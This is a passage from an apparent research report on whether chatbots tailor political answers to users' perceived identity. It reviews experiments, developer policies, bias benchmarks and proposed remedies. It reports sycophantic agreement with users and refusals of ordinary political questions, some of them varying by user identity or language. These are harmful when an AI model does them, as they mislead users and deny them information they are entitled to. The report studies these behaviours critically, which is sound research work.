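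People enjoyed validation and consistently chose chatbots that agreed with them over ones that challenged them. They also considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. Song and colleagues found that the opposing chatbot shifted people's opinions most, although people trusted it least. People who choose their own chatbot may therefore avoid the kind most likely to change their minds.

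### Agreeing with users while moderating them

The best contrary evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how much to invest in a fund. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided after no chat, a chat with an ordinary-style chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The researchers measured polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions.

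The ordinary-style chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller after a chat with it than without a chat. The gap narrowed significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in only one. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but didn't detectably widen it compared with no chat. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the ordinary-style chatbot would push people apart.

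This is probably because the chatbot also gave people useful information. People who lean one way have probably already thought of reasons for it, so they may have learned more from the other 38% of the considerations. On tasks with a correct answer, chatting made people more accurate. It also made them more confident in their choices, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations, so people can become more certain even as their positions converge.

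A simple calculation shows how a chatbot can move towards its users and still bring them closer together. Suppose each user moves a fraction w of the way from their own view to the chatbot's answer. Then:

users' new gap = (1 − w) × users' old gap + w × gap between the answers

The gap between the users' views shrinks whenever the answers are closer together than those views are. The table uses the scale from -10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), with w = 0.2. The hardliners start at -8 and +8, and the moderates at -2 and +2.

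| Chatbot | Answer to left-wing user | Answer to right-wing user | Hardliners' gap (initially 16) | Moderates' gap (initially 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | -1 | -1 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| Tailored answers | -5 | +3 | 14.4 | 4.8 |

The right-wing hardliner gets an answer four points further right than the untailored one, but still five points to the left of their own view. Tailoring therefore makes the chatbot less moderating for the hardliner, but not polarizing. The same tailored answers widen the gap for the moderates. This could easily happen when a chatbot responds to a party label, because a stereotype of a party may be more extreme than the user who mentioned the party.

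The calculation assumes that people move towards the overall position of an answer. They may instead respond to individual arguments, in which case a mild answer full of new reasons for their own side could make them more extreme. The results with one-sided facts fit this alternative better.

John Burn-Murdoch's analysis in the Financial Times (March 2026) depends heavily on the choice between these assumptions. This account of it comes from James Rosen-Birch's critique in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, half of them with beliefs based on survey data, and discuss politics with several chatbots. He estimated each user's new position by giving 80% weight to the original view and 20% to the chatbot's response. He concluded that chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions and towards moderate ones that experts tend to share.

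This is the calculation above with w set to 0.2. A weighted average lies between the two numbers, so a simulated hardliner who gets a milder answer always becomes milder. The analysis can show that chatbots' answers are more moderate than hardliners' views, but it assumes the effect on people instead of measuring it. Rosen-Birch also points out that the research cited for the 20% weight tested chatbots that were instructed to persuade. He argues that sycophancy undermines any claim that chatbots bring opinions together, but the table shows that opinions can converge even when chatbots tailor their answers.

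Conlon and Schwardmann provide stronger evidence of convergence because they measured real choices. They also compared their chatbot's first replies with those of 54 other models and found that its level of sycophancy was typical. The main weakness is the subject matter. One task concerned a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation, and few people already hold a partisan position on that. Someone who has argued about abortion for years might respond differently.

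### Slanted answers and personalised arguments

A chatbot that gives everyone the same slanted answer can change opinions without widening the divide between groups. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that hidden instructions had made liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants discussed obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, and divided a city's budget between four services before and after hearing the chatbot's advice.

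People often moved towards the chatbot's position even when it conflicted with their own party's. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and added 5.5 to veterans' services. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot added 5.0 to education and cut public safety by 6.6. If everyone used the same slanted chatbot, shifts like these could bring the parties' budgets closer together.

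Tailoring is more like giving each person a chatbot slanted towards their own party. In the budget task, these chatbots also moved both parties' choices significantly further in the direction of the slant than the neutral chatbot did. The results were weaker in the discussions of obscure topics. Democrats became less supportive of conservative topics after talking to the liberal chatbot, and Republicans became less supportive of liberal topics after talking to the conservative one, but neither group became significantly more supportive of its own side's topics than users of the neutral chatbot. Fisher and colleagues suggest that Republicans already supported the conservative topics too strongly to move much further. On the liberal topics, the neutral chatbot also moved people to the left.

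An ordinary chatbot can also give every user the same slant. In the experiment on historical summaries that Dolan describes, participants' opinions averaged 3.57 after reading chatbot summaries and 3.47 after reading Wikipedia, with higher scores more liberal. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to use a liberal framing, liberals, moderates and conservatives all shifted in the same direction. Such a shift would move the whole population without necessarily changing the distance between groups.

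In personalised persuasion, the chatbot argues for a fixed conclusion and adapts only its arguments to the user. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They gave some models the person's initial attitude and reasons, and trained others using details such as age and party. On average, personalisation added only 0.43 percentage points to persuasion, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. Telling it to use moral reframing was less effective than the basic instruction.

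These results suggest that a campaign would gain little by matching its arguments to each voter. They don't show that opinion tailoring is harmless, because a chatbot that tailors its opinions changes its conclusions as well as its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

Persuasive chatbots can reduce false beliefs, but they can also reinforce slanted ones. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who found that conversations with a model weakened belief in conspiracy theories, and a preliminary 2026 study in which models were just as good at strengthening such beliefs. Whether a persuasive chatbot improves someone's beliefs therefore depends on what it argues for, and a chatbot that tailors its opinions bases that on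 the user's perceived identity.

### Chatbots with a political identity

Users can also get answers that match their politics by choosing a chatbot with a slant they like, which doesn't need to know anything about them. For example, Gab, a social network popular on the American right, offers a chatbot called Arya. He et al. call Grok the most prominent example of a chatbot with a deliberate ideology, noting that its makers intended it to be "not woke".

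Grok's answers only partly match that description. In the experiments described earlier, it recommended conservative news outlets more widely than ChatGPT, but was no more likely to agree with conservatives in conversation. A single label can also leave out unusual behaviour. Rosen-Birch objects to Burn-Murdoch's description of Grok as "center-right" because the chatbot once called itself "MechaHitler".

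There is some evidence that partisans choose chatbots that match their politics. He et al. cite preliminary work suggesting that Republicans on X prefer Grok to the more neutral Perplexity for fact-checking. In one of their own experiments, 293 people chose between a fact-checking chatbot that used left-leaning news sources and one that used right-leaning sources. Most liberals (88.8%) and most conservatives (64.2%) chose the chatbot that matched their politics.

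Such choices could give liberals and conservatives different information, much as tailoring does. Suppose that the two chatbots' answers scored -5 and +5, and that everyone else picked the opposing chatbot. Liberals would then receive an average answer of -3.9 and conservatives one of +1.4. This gap of 5.3 is about half that of Model B, the imaginary tailoring model from the first section. An identity-swap test would not detect the gap, because neither chatbot changes its answers for anyone.

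A matching slant doesn't have to mislead people, though. Both chatbots that He and colleagues built reduced trust in false headlines, whether or not people saw the chatbot's politics as close to their own. The match mattered only for true headlines from the other side, which gained less trust when a politically distant chatbot confirmed them. But people also changed their minds when a chatbot's verdict was wrong or inconclusive, so an inaccurate partisan chatbot could do real damage.

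### Feelings about the other side

Tailoring could affect how people feel about their opponents even if it doesn't change their positions. Kim and colleagues measured both in the partisan chatbot experiment described earlier, which had 1,983 American participants. They calculated affective polarization from people's warmth towards each party. It was 3.1 points lower when a chatbot from the person's own party disagreed than when it agreed, and 5.3 points lower when a chatbot from the other party agreed. Participants' positions did not measurably change, and nearly all the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later.

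The closest match to a tailoring chatbot was a chatbot from the user's own party that agreed with the user. The researchers used it as the baseline, so the experiment can't show whether such a chatbot increases hostility or merely fails to reduce it.

Talking to a chatbot that represents the other side can reduce hostility, at least briefly. In the last of five studies in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that either played a typical Republican or debated cats and dogs. Warmth towards Republicans was 9.75 points higher on a 100-point scale after the chat with the simulated Republican, but only about a fifth of the effect remained a week later.

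The chatbot didn't have to represent the other party perfectly to correct users' beliefs about it. In another of the studies, the simulated Republican held more extreme views on the environment than real Republicans did, but Democrats' beliefs about Republicans still became more accurate because they had started out even further from the truth. A chatbot that always adopts the user's side would offer fewer such corrections, which is a drawback of tailoring even if it makes nobody more hostile.

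### From one conversation to a population

Timoneda writes that hundreds of millions of people now receive political information tailored to what chatbots have learned about them. But an audit with scripted users can't show how many real people discuss politics with a chatbot, or how many of them change their minds. If such conversations widened the gap by 5.4 points among a tenth of the population and affected nobody else, the gap across the whole population would grow by only about 0.5 points.

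Repeated conversations could make the effect larger, although it probably wouldn't keep growing indefinitely. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Suppose the effect of agreement fades similarly, with 40% remaining after each month, and a monthly conversation adds 2.68 points of extremity. The total would level off at about 2.68 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 4.5 points. Daily conversations could have a larger effect, or people could stop responding to arguments they had heard before.

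The effect on the population also depends on what chatbots replace. A tailored answer might be more one-sided than a newspaper article but less one-sided than a partisan's social media feed. Chatbots could then polarize people who would otherwise have read the newspaper and moderate those who would have read the feed.

A long field experiment could settle much of this. The research proposal *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* would compare six months of unrestricted chatbot use with use under a prompt designed to produce balanced perspectives. This would improve on studies of single conversations, but the balanced prompt might change the chatbot's slant as well as its tailoring, so the comparison couldn't separate the two effects.

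To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers would need to randomly assign people to two versions of the same chatbot. One would tailor its political answers to what it knows about the person, while the other would give everyone the same answers. A third group without a chatbot would show whether chatbots widen or narrow the gap overall. This is a separate question because, as the table of hardliners and moderates shows, tailored answers can be more polarizing than untailored ones but less polarizing than no chatbot at all.

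The researchers would also need to check that the answers differed. With participants' permission, they could run identity-swap tests on questions from real conversations. They should measure positions, certainty and feelings about the other party separately, since these can change independently. Because people discuss politics with their families and neighbours, assigning whole households or communities to the same version would be better than assigning individuals.

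Such an experiment would have to be large. If tailoring moved each side a twentieth of a standard deviation further out, detecting the change with 80% probability would take about 6,300 people in each group. Measuring attitudes beforehand could cut that to about 2,300 if the earlier and later measurements correlated at 0.8. Assigning whole households or communities rather than individuals would raise the number, and so would dropout. Kim and colleagues lost 18% of their participants between two surveys, and a six-month experiment would probably lose more.

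## Do neutrality policies and refusals solve the problem?

Developers commonly try to reduce political slant in three ways: the chatbot declines to give its own view, presents several sides of a question, or gives every user the same answer. Only the third rules out tailoring. A chatbot that declines to recommend a tax increase can still list four benefits and one drawback for a progressive, and one benefit and four drawbacks for a conservative. Presenting several sides also allows tailoring unless the chatbot weights each side the same way for every user.

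### What the rules say

OpenAI's rules address tailoring directly. Under the *Model Spec* (2025), users can override some defaults only with an explicit instruction, while context or a user's history can override weaker guidelines. For example, asking a model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places objectivity among the stronger defaults, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A user can therefore ask for the progressive case for a wealth tax, but the model shouldn't give it just because the user mentions a political party.

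OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, reports that objectivity remains a strong default and that a model shouldn't adopt a viewpoint by guessing what the user prefers. But the revision also encourages models to use more context. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's preferences. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reports that the new guidance tells models to adjust to what they know about a user without overgeneralising, and to use the information silently or mention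 it naturally when possible.

These rules are compatible if the information changes the examples but not the stance. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the choice of examples can favour one side. If the model uses the information without saying so, the tailoring is also harder for the user to notice. The Spec describes a target, and 林 reports that OpenAI's models don't yet fully meet it.

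Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) states the general aim of making Claude "exceptionally helpful while also being honest". The company's standards for political conversations, published in November 2025, are more specific. Under these standards, Claude should avoid "unsolicited political opinions", prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise.

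Anthropic also rewards Claude during training for responses that fit a list of written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A model that tailored its answers would violate this, because it would sound conservative to conservatives and liberal to liberals. Another trait is to present objective data while accepting that it isn't the model's place to "push humans to challenge their perspectives". A model that learned only to avoid challenging people might leave their one-sided views alone.

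The companies' rules don't cover every product that uses their models. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose, but that promise applies to its own products, such as ChatGPT.

### The federal procurement order

A 2025 US executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", seeks to limit federal purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings objects that the order defines ideological bias so broadly that it includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A developer could meet this standard by changing what a model says about those concepts, without making its answers more consistent between users.

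In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that the administration's effort responds to a real anxiety but leaves open what counts as ideological bias, how to measure it, and what would keep the policy from turning into censorship. The choice of measure would matter because an agency that tested only a model's average lean could approve Model B, the imaginary model from the first section that gives left-wing and right-wing users opposite answers.

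### How OpenAI tests for political bias

OpenAI published its test in October 2025. It has about 500 questions, with five versions of a question for each of 100 topics. The versions range from emotionally charged liberal, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative. In the neutral version of the immigration question, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative version, the user says that the country "is being invaded" and asks why it doesn't use the military.

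GPT-5 thinking then scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The scale is strict, since even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount.

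In OpenAI's test, charged liberal questions reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones. In the experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel, answers moved much further for conservatives. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two tests measure different things. Suppose a model starts at -1 on the scale from -10 to +10, and a charged question moves it two points towards the user. It ends at -3 for the liberal and +1 for the conservative. The model moves equally far for both, but its answer to the liberal is three times as far from the centre. A left-leaning baseline could therefore produce OpenAI's result even if the model accommodated both sides equally.

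OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, code and everything else people ask about. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones, and if one in 1,000 did, it would be 10%. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

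The test can catch some tailoring, because a model loses marks if it amplifies a user's slant or leaves out one side. But the slant is in the question, and users in the published examples don't state their identity. Fu and colleagues found that models which resist a user's opinions can still respond strongly to an identity label, so a good score doesn't rule out tailoring to a profile. The grader also scores one answer at a time. Two answers could each contain a fair range of arguments and still emphasise different ones for different users.

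### How Anthropic tests for even-handedness

Anthropic's November 2025 test compares a model's answers to paired requests that approach the same topic from opposing political sides. It contains 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican health care policies. The test includes requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analysis of evidence, as well as questions about what the model would support.

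Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on how even-handed they were, how often they acknowledged opposing views, and how often the tested model refused. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly on even-handedness.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
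| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Llama 4 also refused most often, in 9% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers.

These models are now old, and small differences between their scores mean little. Anthropic tested Claude with the instructions it uses in its public chatbot, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. The company acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the results. The test mainly covers American politics. It also examines only one reply at a time, so it can't show whether a model starts agreeing with the user during a longer conversation.

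The choice of grader is another concern. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for about 92% of individual pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The models grade consistently, but they could share a blind spot. Hall reports that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans, and argues that the public is unlikely to trust companies that evaluate their own models.

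Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which the graders sometimes disagreed. In some of these cases, GPT-5 passed a pair of answers even though one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. The graders' results differed most for Llama 4. A grader that passes polite non-answers could reward a model for helping only one side.

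Brookings criticises both companies' tests for a lack of transparency. The criticism applies more to OpenAI, which has not given outsiders enough detail to reproduce its test. Anthropic released its dataset and its instructions to the grader, so other researchers can rerun or change the test.

### A good score can hide tailoring

Anthropic's test compares a model's responses to opposite requests, while an identity-swap test compares its responses to the same request from different users. Suppose one person asks for an essay defending a Democratic health care plan and another asks for one defending a Republican plan. If the model writes both essays equally well, it is even-handed by Anthropic's test. But if both people then ask which plan is better, the model could tell each of them that their own party's plan is, and comparing the essays would not reveal this.

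Even Anthropic's questions about what the model would support may not reveal the problem, because a model that warmly endorses a left-wing policy when one user asks about it and a right-wing policy when another does treats the two requests alike. The table adds two imaginary models to the three from the first section and shows how each would do on three kinds of test. The test of average lean combines answers from equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users.

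| Model | Average lean | Paired requests | Identity swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leans left for everyone, but helps both sides equally well | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| B: takes each user's side, with equal thoroughness | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| C: gives everyone the same balanced answers and equal help | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| D: gives everyone the same balanced answers, but writes better essays for the left | Passes | Fails | Passes |
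| E: declines every political request | No score | Fails, because it helps neither side | Passes |

Model B passes the tests for a lean and for unequal help, so a developer who relied only on those would have no reason to change it. An identity-swap test would expose Model B, but a model with a fixed slant, or one that never answered, would pass it. Developers therefore need all three tests.

Adding the missing test would take fairly little work. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs contain 2,700 requests. Running each request three times, with the user described as a progressive, as a conservative and not at all, would produce 8,100 answers. A grader could then compare the three answers to each request as well as the two sides of each pair. It would check whether persuasive essays changed in quality with the user, and whether answers about which policy is better changed in their conclusion, facts or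 emphasis.

### What refusal prevents and what it costs

A chatbot that always refuses to take a side can't tell two users that opposite policies are right, but many refusals are easy to overcome. Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and, when one refused to choose an option, repeated the instruction up to five times. Nearly all of them answered after one or two reminders, but Gemini consistently refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor, and sometimes said that it had picked an answer arbitrarily because the user insisted.

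Someone taking a quiz has little need for a chatbot's own answers, so Gemini's refusals do the user almost no harm. Refusing to discuss the subject at all does more harm. A person deciding how to vote on a tax increase may want to know how much revenue it would raise or what its opponents fear, and a chatbot can explain both without recommending a vote. This is presumably why OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal on a political topic as a form of bias.

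From 1949 until the government repealed it in 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall recounts that critics claimed many broadcasters avoided such issues because covering one meant giving time to all sides. A developer that faces complaints whenever its chatbot discusses abortion has a similar incentive to make it avoid the subject.

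Cautious models can also avoid answering questions that have a clear answer. In February 2024, Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and told the user that it was up to each person to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer. Hall uses the case to argue that a model should explain the trade-offs when a dispute is about values but state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming.

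Refusals can depend on the user's identity. In the experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed to give a usable answer more often to conservative users than to liberal ones. Refusals can also depend on the language of the question. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's Bard declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. This gave people different access to information depending on the language they used, though it was probably not an attempt to please Russian speakers.

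A high refusal rate can also make tailoring look smaller than it is. Suppose Model B started to refuse 90% of political questions. If an auditor counted each refusal as a neutral answer, the measured gap between left-wing and right-wing users would fall from 10 points to 1, but the gap among the questions it did answer would still be 10. Auditors should therefore report the refusal rate for each group separately from the gap in the answers given.

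A chatbot can also tailor a conversation without giving a verdict, as DeepSeek V4 Flash often did in Timoneda's abortion conversations, so a rule against personal opinions wouldn't prevent this kind of tailoring.

### If full neutrality is impossible

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that no model can be completely neutral. As Brookings summarises it, training data contains biases, users bring their own political signals into a conversation, and even a moderate position is a distinct political perspective. For example, a chatbot that recommends a small tax increase as a compromise has rejected both a large increase and no increase at all. Perfect neutrality may also sometimes be undesirable.

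Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality. A model could refuse some political questions, present all the reasonable viewpoints, or label a biased answer as not neutral. Each option has a drawback. Presenting the reasonable viewpoints requires someone to decide which ones qualify, and a label is useful only if the developer can recognise the bias. Brookings sees its own results as evidence that these measures are limited, because most chatbots quickly stopped refusing.

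The argument is convincing about a model's lean, but it is a weaker excuse for tailoring. A developer can see that a chatbot has recommended a tax increase to one user and opposed it to another without knowing where the true centre is. Some facts about a user are relevant, but developers can decide in advance which ones should matter.

Tailored answers also need a different label from answers with a fixed slant, which could be labeled "This answer leans left". A more useful label for a tailored answer would be "This answer draws on your saved political views", perhaps with a button to see the answer without them.

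Instructing a model to be neutral is another approximation. In an experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Americans rated the resulting answers as less biased and better. However, Fu and colleagues found that giving models a political persona barely changed how far their answers shifted for different users, so an instruction that moves a model's baseline to the centre may do little to reduce tailoring.

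### Training models to ignore who is asking

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried an early remedy for the tailoring itself. They generated training examples from claims with known answers and paired each claim with an invented user who agreed or disagreed with it at random. The user's opinion gave no information about the right answer, so a model could do well only by ignoring it. They left out claims the model couldn't judge correctly without the opinion, because those examples might have taught it to guess.

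The training described earlier also modestly reduced matching on political questions. This is encouraging because political questions have no answer key and so couldn't be used as training examples. But the examples made the answer independent of the user's opinion, and the response to identity labels may have a separate cause.

A developer could adapt the method by pairing each contested question with randomly chosen identities and training the model to give the same answer to all of them. Someone would have to choose that answer, and if it favoured one side, the training would turn Model B into Model A, which is consistent but slanted. The developer would also have to include cases where identity matters, such as a question about which tax rules apply to farmers. Otherwise the model might learn to ignore a user's identity even when it is relevant.

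### Hiding the user's identity

A developer can withhold identity information from a model instead of training the model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026) propose self-blinding, in which a model can consult a copy of itself that hasn't seen the potentially biasing details and use the copy's answer in its reply. In principle, this is more reliable than telling a model to disregard what it has read. When Zhang and colleagues tried such an instruction on a test of harmful requests, the differences in responses between users grew.

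It is hard to decide what to hide. Suppose somebody writes, "I'm a conservative Republican with a farm in Iowa. Would a wealth tax be good for the country?" The party label is irrelevant to the tax's effects, so it can be hidden. The farm might be useful for an example, but it also hints at the user's politics. Even if both are removed and the prompt contains nothing else about the user, the wording of the question can still change the answer.

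A blinded copy would also keep the model's usual lean. If its default answer is left-leaning, the conservative would get that answer instead of a tailored one. This is more consistent, though the user may not consider it fairer. With both answers available, the product could also show the user when their identity had changed the conclusion.

### Giving users control of memory

Deleting saved memories or turning the memory feature off keeps a stored profile out of later conversations, but it doesn't remove the party affiliation a user mentioned two messages ago. It also relies on users to fix a problem they can't easily see.

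OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings that let users adjust ChatGPT's tone and give it standing instructions, and says these controls "don't change the facts". That boundary is sensible, but it still allows tailoring, because a chatbot can change which true facts it mentions. In the small experiment by Karadal and Kekulluoglu, saved political views changed what ChatGPT's answers emphasized.

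A more precise memory control would let a user allow the chatbot to remember their job, town and preference for short answers, but stop it from using their political or religious views unless asked. This would fit OpenAI's rule that a change of viewpoint requires an explicit request. Developers would still need to test whether the control worked, because a job and a town can reveal a lot about someone's politics.

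To detect tailoring that comes from a stored profile, auditors would have to test these products with memory switched on. Brookings switched it off where it could, which was reasonable for comparing the chatbots' default positions.

### Showing several answers at once

Ghosh and colleagues propose changing the interface instead. Most chatbots give one answer in one voice. In a multi-persona interface, the user would see several characters with different perspectives side by side, usually generated by the same underlying model. If the user asked about the tax increase, one character might base its argument on fairness, another on economic growth and a third on the difficulty of collecting the money.

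Chatbot replies are private, so users don't usually see what others are told. Presenting the arguments from each side could help with this. A progressive would see roughly what a conservative might have received, so neither would mistake one side's case for the whole subject. Users would also have to compare the arguments themselves. Ghosh and colleagues consider this an advantage because a single polished answer encourages people to leave the thinking to the chatbot.

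Ghosh and colleagues base their proposal on a review of earlier research and do not test whether such an interface reduces tailoring. They note that most work on pluralistic AI relies on automated measures or expert judgements, so there is little evidence about how real users respond. They also cite a finding that models can drift noticeably from an assigned persona within about eight turns. Perspectives that are distinct at the start of a conversation might therefore become harder to tell apart later.

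Showing answers from several personas doesn't stop a model from tailoring all of them to the user, and the personas may share the same memory of that user. Suppose an anonymous user sees a left-wing answer at -5 and a right-wing answer at +5, while a conservative sees a weak left-wing answer at -2 and a strong right-wing one at +8. Both users see both sides, but the average moves from 0 to +3 for the conservative. An identity-swap test should therefore compare everything on the screen, including the order of the answers and which of them the user has hidden.
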